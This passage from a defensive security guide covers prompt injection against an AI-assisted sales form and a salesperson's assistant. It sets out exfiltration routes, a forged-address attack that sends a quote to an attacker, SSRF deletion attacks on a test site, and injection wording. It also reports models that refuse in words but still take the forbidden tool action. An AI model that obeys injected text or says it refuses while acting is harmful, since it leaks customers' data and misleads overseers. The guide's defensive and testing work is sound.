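The sales form avoids all of this by allowing no links or images in CRM summaries. This is slightly less convenient for the salesperson, who has to open the visitor's website from the directory entry instead of clicking a link in the summary. An empty list needs no maintenance, but the CRM must display the summary as plain text and not automatically turn addresses into links.

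### How much can still leak

With every free-text channel closed, an attacker may still learn something from what the system visibly does. The number of submissions needed depends on how many different outcomes the attacker can tell apart. If a secret contains B bits and each submission has one of V visible outcomes, the attacker needs at least

n = B / log₂ V

submissions, rounded up. A yes or no has two outcomes and carries one bit. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 outcomes and carries log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits.

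The table compares a 96-bit key with a list of 5,000 customers. At 50 characters per customer and 8 bits per character, the list contains 2 million bits. The web address is 2,000 characters long and uses only letters and digits.

| What the attacker can see | Bits per submission | Submissions for the key | Submissions for the customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 | 96 | 2,000,000 |
| One of 72 template replies | 6.17 | 16 | About 324,000 |
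| A score from 0 to 100 | 6.66 | 15 | About 300,000 |
| One freely written web address | About 11,900 | 1 | 168 |

Closing the free-text channels makes bulk theft impractical. At 1,000 submissions a month, copying the customer list through a visible score would take 25 years, and copying it through a yes-or-no answer would take about 167. Compressing the list might save the attacker a large part of that time, but not enough to make the theft practical. An email with a free-text body is riskier than a web address because the body could hold the whole list at once.

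If a developer ever puts the key back in the prompt, the template replies alone could reveal it in 16 submissions, even though the server checks every word in those replies. So few submissions would attract no attention on a form that gets 33 a day. A good limit on destinations therefore doesn't justify keeping short secrets in the context.

These are minimums for an attacker who can make the model's answer depend exactly on the secret. If 10% of the yes-or-no answers are wrong, each answer carries about 0.53 bits, and the attacker needs around 181 submissions for the key. Phone calls would also be an awkward visible answer, because the attacker would have to take dozens of sales calls.

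Some secrets are only one bit, such as whether a rival firm is already a customer. Reducing the number of visible outcomes doesn't protect these secrets much, so whatever determines the visible outcome must not have access to the answer.

### What destination limits do not stop

A perfect allowlist would not stop the consultant who invents a deadline to get a sales call. The false deadline he enters in the form only has to affect the lead score, which both the CRM and the salesperson are supposed to receive.

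Altered records are also out of its reach, since the $0 reservation in Tenable's test never had to leave the company's own system.

Permitted recipients can also receive harmful text. The salesperson has to be on the list for alerts and summaries, so an attacker who gets a false claim into a summary doesn't need another destination. For example, a salesperson who reads in the summary that the sales director has agreed to a discount may repeat the offer to the attacker on the phone.

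## Enforcing the separation in the system's design

The points table and the list of destinations work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, because ordinary code makes the final decision. A company would need less of this code if its model reliably ignored injected instructions. The best models of 2026 come much closer to that than earlier ones, but they still fail too often for a company to put a stranger's message in the same context as customer records and an email tool.

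### How often current models obey injected text

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 models take harmful actions and conceal them. They made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least. The attackers could watch the whole conversation, which made attacks easier than they would be through a form. But attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can develop attacks on a resistant one.

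Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had held six competitions of this kind by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Model developers now test new models on attacks collected this way. They often report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which is closer to a persistent attacker's chance of success than the single-attempt rate.

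The first column of figures below comes from the developers' own reports. OpenAI published the GPT figures in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (a safety report released with the model), and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5. The second column comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark in which the security company PromptArmor added attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

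| Model | Gray Swan attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | PromptArmor's attacks, share of test cases that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | no figure | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | no figure | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | no figure | 91.4% |

The first column can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model is safer, because the two companies may not have used the same selection of Gray Swan's attacks. The second column can't show this either, because the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 overlap. Newer models aren't always an improvement. In PromptArmor's tests, 31.4% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse. Anthropic did improve on Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, ranks Mythos 5.1 as the company's most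 robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the trials were independent, it would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

The earlier estimate of losses assumed that a campaign to steal customer records succeeds 30% of the time, which gave an expected loss of $3,000 a month. For Opus 5, a 2.0% chance of success would reduce this to $200, and a 10.0% chance to $1,000. Either saving is worthwhile, but the company can't tell which figure is closer to the truth for its own form, and a company that picks a cheaper model may save much less. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a set of models that included older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini, reported that 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by a model.

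Success rates also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models and tested it on a copy of an injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red in training too. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction in failures, but the attacker was much like the one Astra had trained against.

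### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

Developers can add defences around a model, but published results can overstate how well these work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks designed for each one. The methods included automated search, which tries many wordings and keeps changing the ones that come closest to working. Most of the 12 defences failed against more than 90% of these attacks.

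The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of attacks written before the defence existed. A defence can stop every attack in such a collection and still fail against an attacker who has studied the defence. The 12 defences included special wording around untrusted text, extra training for the model, and separate detectors. The detectors included PromptGuard and DataSentinel, the two that did badly on ordinary résumés.

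Some of these attacks needed many attempts or access to the model's internals, which a visitor to the sales form doesn't have. But the visitor can practise on a private copy of the system, including any defence whose design is public.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes deterministic controls from model robustness and from monitoring. A deterministic control is a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as the list of allowed recipients, that the wording of an input cannot change. The rule may still contain a mistake or be bypassed, but programmers can look for both problems by reading the code.

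### The limits of a marked data block

A simple measure that resembles structural separation is to put the visitor's text between two markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. *ResumeShield* compares this measure with filtering. Jay Barach generated 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with an injection. Half of the injections used well-known phrases, and the other half paraphrased those phrases to get past the filter.

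With no defence, all 72 attacks changed the screening result. Removing only phrases that looked like instructions left 61.1% of attacks working, and removing only hidden text left 33.3%. With all the filters on, 12 attacks (16.7%) still worked. The marked block stopped all 72, even with every filter switched off.

That zero can't be used to predict how a real model would perform, because Barach's screener was a short program instead of a language model. The program obeys orders outside the marked block and never obeys orders inside it, so no attack inside the block could have succeeded. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to do worse, but maintains that separation would still beat filtering.

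Even this doesn't follow, because the program's rule also decided the ranking of the results. If a real model obeyed 20% of the orders inside the block, the block alone would let 20% of attacks succeed, which is worse than the filters' 16.7%. Using both would let about 3.3% succeed if their failures were independent. It makes sense to use both, since Barach measured the time for filtering and marking at under half a millisecond per document. But the markers are still text that the model may disregard.

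Barach also describes a dilemma for résumé cheats. The only injections his detectors missed were in plain view on the page, where a recruiter could read them. In the first version of the sales form, nobody reads a message before the model acts on it, so an attacker can write a paraphrased order in plain view without facing that dilemma.

### A model that can only fill in fields

A stronger design removes the model's ability to do harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* bases its designs on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Its résumé screener follows this principle by using a separate call for each résumé and fixed fields. The sales form's new reply step follows it too. The model has no access to tools or customer records and returns only a product and a month, which the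 server checks against lists of allowed values. If either value isn't listed, the enquiry goes to a salesperson.

Many model providers let a developer specify the format of the model's answer. Their software blocks any token that would break the format, so the model can't return a paragraph where a month should be. The server should check the values anyway, since the provider's software might have a fault or a developer might later switch providers.

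Even if the model followed a message's instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, it couldn't send the list because it has neither the list nor an email tool. At most, it could return the wrong product or month, which the attacker could also have caused by lying in the message.

This protection depends on short lists of allowed values. If a developer adds a third field called "notes" that accepts any text, the typed format can carry new instructions to whatever reads the notes next.

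Honest visitors also get less useful replies. If the office manager asks whether the software works with her firm's calendar, she gets a template about room booking, and a salesperson has to answer her question later. That seems a small loss for a form meant to start a sales conversation.

### Two models, of which only one can act

Some systems have to do more than fill in two fields. Suppose the company wants its form to book calls as well. Willison proposed a design for such cases in 2023, with one model that reads untrusted text and another that can use tools. On the sales form it would work like this:

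1. The server stores the visitor's message under the name MESSAGE. It tells the acting model that a confirmed enquiry has arrived and that the company wants to book a call.
2. The acting model, which can't see the message, asks for the visitor's preferred time.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, finds "Thursday at 3" in the message. The server checks that this is a time and stores it under the name TIME.
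4. The acting model requests a booking at TIME. It still hasn't seen the value. The server fills it in when it runs the calendar tool.

No part of the message enters the acting model's context, so an instruction in the message can't make that model search the CRM. The reading model may follow the instruction, but the most it can do is return something other than a time, which the server will reject.

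The design stops working if a developer lets the acting model read the reading model's free-text answer, even just to check it. That answer can contain the attacker's instructions, which would then reach the model that can act on them.

### How a fixed plan can carry an attacker's address

Keeping orders away from the acting model protects the sequence of steps. It doesn't protect the values that pass through them.

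Take the salesperson's AI assistant, which can read the CRM and send email. An attacker has filled in the form under Dana Whitlock's name, with the message "I have a new email address, please use this one". The next day a salesperson tells the assistant: "Send Dana her quote. Her new address is in her latest message." The acting model writes a plan from that request alone:

```
message = latest_message("Dana Whitlock")
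address = read(message, "email address")
quote   = get_quote("Whitlock Rowe Architects")
send_email(to=address, attach=quote)
```

In the second line, the reading model extracts the attacker's address. The extraction is accurate because the message contains that address, and the model follows no order in making it. The assistant then carries out the plan as written and sends a confidential quote to the attacker.

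The false message is data injection, so even a model with a 0% injection rate would extract the same address.

### Tracking where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this problem with a design called CaMeL. The acting model writes a fixed plan like the one above as code before any untrusted text is read. A special program then runs the code line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it.

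For the quote, the records would look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| message | A stranger, through the form | Sales team |
| address | A stranger, through the form | Sales team |
| quote | The company's CRM | Sales team and the address on Dana's account |

Before running the last line, the program checks the company's rule for the email tool, which says that every recipient must be allowed to read everything in the email. The attacker's address isn't on the quote's list of readers, so the program stops. It can offer to use the address on the account or ask the salesperson what to do.

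When the assistant combines several values, only people who may read all of them may read the result. Write R(x) for the set of permitted readers of x. For a value y made from x₁ to xₙ,

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

Only the sales team may read a salesperson's private note. If the assistant adds that note to Dana's quote, the same restriction applies to the whole email, and the program won't send it even to Dana's real address. Combining the two shrinks the set of permitted readers, whereas under the rule for influence, a result collects the labels of everyone who affected any part of it.

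*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels but lets its acting model choose one step at a time instead of requiring the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text and shows the model only a name for it. The model can ask to read the text, but from then on the software treats everything the model produces as untrusted and refuses tool requests that need a trusted source. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL for tasks in which the second step depends on the result of the first.

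Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. For "Do whatever this customer asks", the steps can't be planned until something reads the customer's message. An agent that handles such requests has to let the message determine its actions, which is exactly what an attacker needs. FIDES would let the model read the message and then block the dangerous tools, which for many of these requests amounts to handing the task to a person.

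Someone also has to maintain the labels. If the company imports 5,000 old CRM records and labels them all as trusted, the system will treat any stranger's message among them as trusted. People also write the rules for each tool by hand, and a careless rule can allow what the labels were meant to prevent.

Neither system can verify that text is true. If the reading model writes a misleading summary of a message, CaMeL will correctly label the summary as coming from a stranger and still show it to the salesperson, who is allowed to read it.

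CaMeL and FIDES would be excessive for the sales form, because its model no longer needs any tools. They make more sense for the salesperson's assistant, which has to combine strangers' messages with private records and act on the result.

### When human approval works

When a rule blocks an action, the usual alternative is to ask a person to approve it. Claw Times reported that Salesforce did this for Agentforce's emails after the PipeLeak attack. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that a product isn't really an agent if a person has to approve every operation.

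Paz is right that approving everything would interrupt the agent's work, but Salesforce's reported change covers only email, so most of that work can continue. It is harder to know whether the person approving the emails will notice a bad one.

Human approval can fail when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the company had kept the first version of the sales form and asked a salesperson to approve each CRM search and each email, about 2,000 requests a month. The earlier estimates put theft and spam campaigns together at 0.07 a month, or one every 14 months, so the salesperson would approve about 28,000 harmless requests between campaigns. The salesperson would read less carefully over time, and reading every request carefully would leave no time for selling.

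Approval is more likely to work when requests are rare and the person has access to information that the software doesn't. If the assistant needs approval only to send customer data to an address that isn't on the account, the salesperson might get five requests a month. The salesperson can phone Dana on the number in the directory and ask whether her address has changed.

A confirmation screen's content matters as much as how often it appears. A request such as "Send Dana her quote?" is easy to approve without checking, and if the model wrote it, an attacker may have influenced the wording. The server should build the request from its own data and show the full address, the attached files, and a note that the address came from a web form and differs from the one on Dana's account.

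The server should also decide when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI tests a weaker arrangement, in which written instructions tell the model when to stop and ask. OpenAI reports that, in workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the approval instructions cut the rate of unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks didn't fall (4.3% without the approval instructions and 4.5% with them).

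Instructing the model to ask for approval helps prevent ordinary mistakes, of which the older model made many. But a model that is following an attacker's instructions may not identify an action as one that needs approval. If the email tool blocks sending until the server has recorded a person's approval, the safeguard doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### The redesigned sales form

With these designs, the sales form handles the office manager's enquiry in six steps:

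1. The server checks all eight form values. It saves the enquiry as unconfirmed and sends the fixed confirmation email.
2. After she confirms her address, a first model call reads her message and nothing else. It returns a product, a month and the words in the message that support each. The server checks both values against its lists and looks for the supporting words in the message.
3. Ordinary code looks up her firm in the business directory and adds up the points. It also asks the CRM for the date of any earlier contact, which only the salesperson sees.
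4. The server fills in a reply template and sends it to the confirmed address.
5. A second model call reads the message and the text of the company website, and writes a summary. The CRM displays it as plain text, under the heading "Claims made by the visitor" and beside the original message.
6. If the score is 70 or more, the server alerts a salesperson, up to the daily limit of 15 alerts.

Neither model call has a tool, a key or another customer's record in its context. The name, company, campaign tag and page address no longer reach a model, since no model needs them. This removes most rows from the input table without any filtering. An attacker can still type "Team size:" into the message, but the code that awards points for team size reads the menu value directly.

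Keeping the summary in its own call prevents text on the website from affecting the product or the month, but the company then pays for a second model call for each enquiry. It could save that money by dropping the summary, since a salesperson can read a 2,000-character message in a minute or two.

The limits on images, links and recipients described earlier still apply to the salesperson's assistant, but it may also email a customer's own data to the address on that customer's account. A person must approve any other email, using a screen that the server builds.

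| Attacker's goal | Control that blocks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a score by giving the model an order | The model returns no score, and code adds up the points | An order can still change the product and the month, worth at most 40 points |
| Raise a score with false facts | Unverified claims can earn at most 50 points | A real firm can invent a deadline and get a call |
| Send chosen text to a stranger | A fixed confirmation email, then a template sent only to a confirmed address | A stranger may get one unwanted confirmation email a day |
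| Steal customer records through the form | The model calls have no tools and no other customers' records | A developer may add a tool or more data later |
| Steal customer records through the assistant | Code checks each recipient against the account, and outside images and links are off | A person may approve the wrong address, or an account may hold a wrong one |
| Steal the integration key through a model | The key is in the server's protected settings | Someone may break into the server by other means |
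| Mislead a salesperson through the summary | The heading and the original message show where the claims came from | The salesperson may believe them anyway |

The control in the last row is the weakest because it relies on a busy salesperson to read a heading. A model more resistant to prompt injection would also help most here. If it ignores injected instructions, it will at least report what the visitor wrote, and the salesperson can then judge whether to believe it.

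## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

The redesigned sales form should stop a visitor from reading other customers' records or controlling what the company says, but only if the code matches the design. A developer may have left the old email tool connected or made a mistake in a check, and neither would show on the diagram.

To find out, the team can turn each "the attacker cannot" statement into a test with a result that someone can observe.

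| The attacker cannot | Test | Result that disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| Put free text in the team-size field | Send the server a sentence as the team size | The sentence appears in the CRM or in a saved context |
| Get another customer's record through the form | Put a unique string in a dummy record, then attack the form | The string appears on any outbound channel |
| Choose the words of the reply | Confirm a test address and submit injected orders | A reply matches none of the 72 permitted versions |
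| Earn more than 50 points with unverified claims | Claim the best product, the earliest date and the largest team | The score is above 50 |
| Get the salesperson's assistant to email a quote to a new address | Make the assistant request it without approval | The test mail server receives the quote |

One counterexample disproves any of these, because ordinary code is supposed to enforce them every time. How often an injected order changes the product or the month depends on the model, so the team can only estimate it.

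### Markers and altered requests

The team should run these tests on a copy of the system with invented customers. A test mail server keeps messages instead of delivering them, and a proxy (a program that all web requests pass through) records where each request goes.

The tester puts a marker, such as 16 random letters, in the notes of a dummy customer. If the marker turns up in an email, text from that record has leaked. The tester puts different markers in a salesperson's private note, the system prompt and a dummy integration key, to show where any leaked text came from. The tester then submits attacks and searches every outbound channel for the markers, including domain-name lookups, alerts and logs. Some matches are legitimate. For example, the system prompt's marker belongs in requests to the company that runs the model, but not in a reply.

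Searching only the replies would miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems of cooperating AI agents, using models from the GPT-4o period. Private data appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs, but the figure rose to 68.9% when the search included the agents' messages to each other and their shared memory. Checking only the final output would therefore have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. This is a strict definition of a leak because it includes data that never left the system, but stored messages can leak later.

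A model may also alter the marker. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which uses a marker to detect leaked test questions, first searches for an exact copy, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near matches with up to about four changed characters. The tester should also search for common encodings of the marker. Before trusting an empty result, they should send the marker through each channel on purpose and check that the search finds it.

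Some leaks appear only as a changed decision, which a text search cannot detect. To test for them, the tester can submit the same enquiry twice, once with the firm in the CRM and once without it. If the replies differ, they reveal to the visitor whether the firm has been in contact before.

To test the form fields, the tester skips the web page and sends requests straight to the server. These should include an unlisted campaign tag, a page address with a sentence added, a message over the limit and a company website on the internal network. Sending one field twice with different values is also useful, because the check may read the first value while later code uses the second. An error message alone doesn't prove that the server rejected the request, so the tester should also confirm that the server saved no enquiry and made no model call.

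### What counts as a successful attack

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks four questions about each attack on an agent framework: did the attacker's text reach the model, did the model's plan change, did the model request the sensitive action, and did the request's details match what the attacker wanted? Dummy tools recorded each request without carrying it out. In 21.6% of 14,560 runs, the text reached the model but the attack did not meet the criteria for full or partial success. Counting those runs as successful attacks would have exaggerated the danger.

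Success rates also depend on what the attack has to achieve. Attacks that only had to make the model output a chosen string succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for attacks that had to make it take a sensitive action. A single combined rate would be a poor estimate of either risk, so for the sales form, the team should count changed scores, changed replies and leaked records separately.

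A model can refuse in its text and still send the email, so a test that checks only the text can miss the failure. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found 219 cases across six models in which the model refused in words while requesting the forbidden action, even with a system prompt that stressed safety. Testing in ordinary chat is no substitute for testing with tools, since *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that models went ahead with tool requests they had refused in chat, with a gap of up to 66%. Both studies used openly harmful user requests rather than instructions hidden in data, but the measurement problem is the same.

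The opposite mistake is to count every answer without a refusal as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when another model judged the answers.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful even if the defence detects it after the harmful action. The sales form's tests should do the same, because an alert can't recover a customer list that has already been sent.

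### Replacing the model with a hostile stub

Weak code can look safe in testing if the real model never requests the action that the code should block. To test the code separately, the team can replace the model with a stub, a program that returns whatever the tester scripts. Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit for building AI agents, includes a test model that calls every available tool by default and a setting that blocks accidental requests to real models. Calling each tool once is a start, but a hostile stub should try many versions of every forbidden request.

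In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) show why the versions matter by running 33 working attack variants against four kinds of check. Some variants disguised a forbidden request, for example by adding a second recipient to an email or writing a number as text.

| Check | Variants it would let through |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 of 33 |
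| Simple checks on each tool's inputs | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened checks on each tool's inputs | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 1 of 33 |

The simple and hardened checks performed about equally against fixed attacks, but the hardened checks did much better when the attacker varied the inputs. In a test with fixed attacks on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, 21% of attacks got past the simple checks and 22% got past the hardened ones. In a simulation where the attacker had 25 attempts and varied the inputs, the figures were 85% for the simple checks and 31% for the hardened ones. A team that tested only with the real model would have had no reason to prefer the hardened checks.

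The sales form's model has no tools, so its stub attacks by returning bad values: a product that isn't on the list, a month followed by a sentence, supporting words that aren't in the message, and a summary containing a link and an image. The assistant's stub should also request an email to an approved address with a second recipient added, load an outside image, and change the address on an account before sending an invoice there. Against the first version of the sales form, a stub would search the CRM and email the results to a stranger on the first attempt, so the test would fail without anyone writing an injection.

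The tester also has to find out what happens when a control breaks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks that allow a tool request if they crash, so that faulty checks don't block legitimate work. That default is wrong for emailing customer data, so the tester can make the account lookup fail and confirm that nothing is sent. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) uses a simulated network that counts every call, which would expose a request that the software reported as denied but sent anyway.

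If human approval is one of the controls, the stub should request it repeatedly. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, with approval as the main defence and no fixed rules on tool requests, a fully hostile model got a severe action through in every run. Allowing only one approval request per task reduced this to 17.3% of runs. The simulation assumed the reviewer's error rate, so the exact figures mean little, but a limit on requests is easy to add and test.

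Finally, someone should break each control on purpose, for instance by deleting the recipient check, and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, they don't cover that control. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) uses deliberate faults like this to check whether its tests detect broken policy logic.

Testing with a stub can't show whether permitted text is true. In experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, the attack that survived the strictest checks was a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. A misleading summary in the CRM is the same kind of problem.

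### The same lead with and without added text

To measure how much the model affects scoring, the tester submits the same enquiry with and without an injected instruction and compares the points. In the redesigned form, the instruction can change only the product and the month, so the tester should record those as well.

Some differences will appear even without an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) runs its target models on the same documents without the injection and subtracts the rate at which the suspicious behaviour occurs anyway. For the sales form, the tester can submit the plain enquiry several times to see how much its score varies.

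A third version, in which a harmless sentence of the same length replaces the attack, helps separate the effect of the attacker's instruction from the effect of extra text. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows why this control is needed. Giving a malicious tool a threatening name lowered GPT-5-mini's attack success rate by 11.0 percentage points, but a neutral name of similar length and format lowered it by 8.5 points, so the threatening words probably explained little of the change. Even two sets of runs with identical inputs differed by about two points.

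Suppose the tester submits 100 pairs, and the score is higher with the added order in 11, lower in one and unchanged in 88. If the order had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The order therefore probably works, though only on about one enquiry in ten.

### How many tries are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with seeing no successes, at 95% confidence. This rate is roughly 3/n when n is above 30.

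| Tries with no success | Highest compatible rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

Published tests sometimes report this limit. *NetInjectBench* (2026) found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios with a policy check in place, and gives an upper limit of 1.58%. This is slightly above 3/240, or 1.25%, because it comes from a more cautious formula. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding none doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and that readers should also ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them.

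The last row is a practical reason to enforce limits in code, since few companies will run 5,800 tests every time they change a prompt. For the product and the month, 300 tests are probably enough, because an attacker can't gain more points by injecting an instruction than by lying about those fields.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. In the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, the best attack on Qwen2.5-7B behind the hardened checks succeeded 23% of the time after one attempt and still 23% after ten. Ten independent attempts would have raised the success rate to about 93%. Instead, the attack worked nearly every time on some tasks and never on others. Sending one message 300 times therefore tests little more than that message. The team should send 300 different enquiries, each in a fresh context.

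### Why a fixed set of attacks is too easy

Even 300 varied messages only sample the attacks that the tester thought of, and an attacker can look for others. Ying and colleagues tested the same set of attack goals with different wordings and disguises. In text form, the familiar order to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 0.2% of runs, while text pretending that the task was already complete succeeded in 16.6%. Instructions in hidden characters never worked as plain text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when they arrived in a file. A team that tested only the weakest method would have greatly underestimated its risk.

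A real attacker keeps the method that works and improves it, which is how adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences described earlier. A fixed set of test attacks helps the team notice when a change makes the system worse, but before launch the team should also give someone the full design, a private copy of the system and a few days to find new attacks. Programs can do part of this work. *CART* (2026) describes one that adapts its attacks to a target and tests agents with mock email, web and database tools. The team should report the best attack's success rate as well as the average.

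### TicketOracle and the effect of changing the model

A company can replace its model by editing one line of configuration. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) measures how much difference this makes, using a test concert website called TicketOracle. The site's AI assistant has one tool, which runs on the site's own server and can fetch any web address. That server also runs an administrative interface that outsiders can't reach but the assistant can, because its requests come from the same machine. The sales form runs a similar risk when its server fetches a web address that a visitor typed in.

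In April 2026 they tried five attacks on seven models:

- probing: checking whether a service is running on an internal port;
- reading: fetching users' private details;
- changing: deleting a user or an event;
- blind request: making a change that returns an empty response, which the researchers confirmed from a server log;
- planted review: storing instructions in a concert review, which the assistant reads when another user asks about the event.

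The first four attacks arrived through the chat window. The planted review is the closest to a form submission, and it was tested with both an ordinary prompt and a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials.

| Model | Probing | Reading | Changing | Blind request | Review, ordinary prompt | Review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
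| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same code, the deletion attack worked every time on five models and never on the other two. A company that switched from GPT-5.2, which resisted the attack, to one of those five to save money would lose all the protection it had observed. A model's behavior in one scenario also doesn't predict its behavior in another, since Gemini refused to probe a port but deleted records in all ten trials.

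The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model. Against the planted review, it helped GPT-oss but not Llama, where the attack succeeded in all ten trials, up from six without the hardening. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say the hardening amplified the attack on Llama, but the evidence is weak. Even if the trials were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time, and they weren't independent because all ten took place in one conversation. An attack that fails in ten trials could also still have a fairly high success rate, so the zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude don't show that either model is safe.

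The scoring may have missed some successful attacks. Except for the blind request, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result in its reply. An assistant that deleted a user without mentioning it would have been scored as safe.

If the server had refused to fetch internal addresses, it would have blocked the requests to the administrative interface whichever of the seven models was used. The company would need to retest that rule only when the code or the network changed, but it needs to repeat tests that depend on the model for every new version. Since a provider may update a model without changing its name, the company should request a fixed version where one is available.

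### Changes that reopen the threat model

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New form field or attachment | Who controls it, and which model calls and stored records it reaches |
| New tool, or more permissions for an old one | Every attacker goal that failed the path test, using the stub |
| New enrichment source | Who can write there, and what else is in the same context |
| New or edited template | Every value that can fill its slots |
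| New model, model version or prompt | Every test that involves the model |
| New allowed domain or recipient | Who controls it, and whether it redirects or fetches other addresses |
| Lapsed domain registration | Every allowlist that includes the domain, and logs of recent requests to it |
| New software that reads stored enquiries | A full input table for that software |

Small edits can change how often attacks succeed. When Karamchandani and colleagues replaced the alarming names of malicious tools with neutral ones in one test suite, attack success rose by 11.7 points on GPT-5-mini and 13.2 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. Renaming a tool should therefore count as a prompt change, even if the tool still works the same way.

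A lapsed domain is easy to miss because it can expire without anyone at the company changing anything, as in ForcedLeak. A small program can check the registration of every allowed domain each week and warn the domain's owner a month before it expires. The team should also review the whole threat model at least once a year, because several small changes can together create an attack path that no single change would.

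### What to log

When something goes wrong, the team needs to reconstruct what the model read and what the software did with the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the raw input, the source of any retrieved text and the outputs of tools. They also suggest storing a hash of retrieved text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. An investigator could use a hash of the company website to tell whether its owner had edited the page since the attack.

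For each enquiry, the sales form should record the submitted values, the exact context of each model call, the model and prompt versions, the raw answers, any check that refused a value, and the destination of every message. Twenty refused month values in one afternoon would suggest that someone is trying out different wordings. These logs contain personal data and text written by strangers, so the company should limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule.

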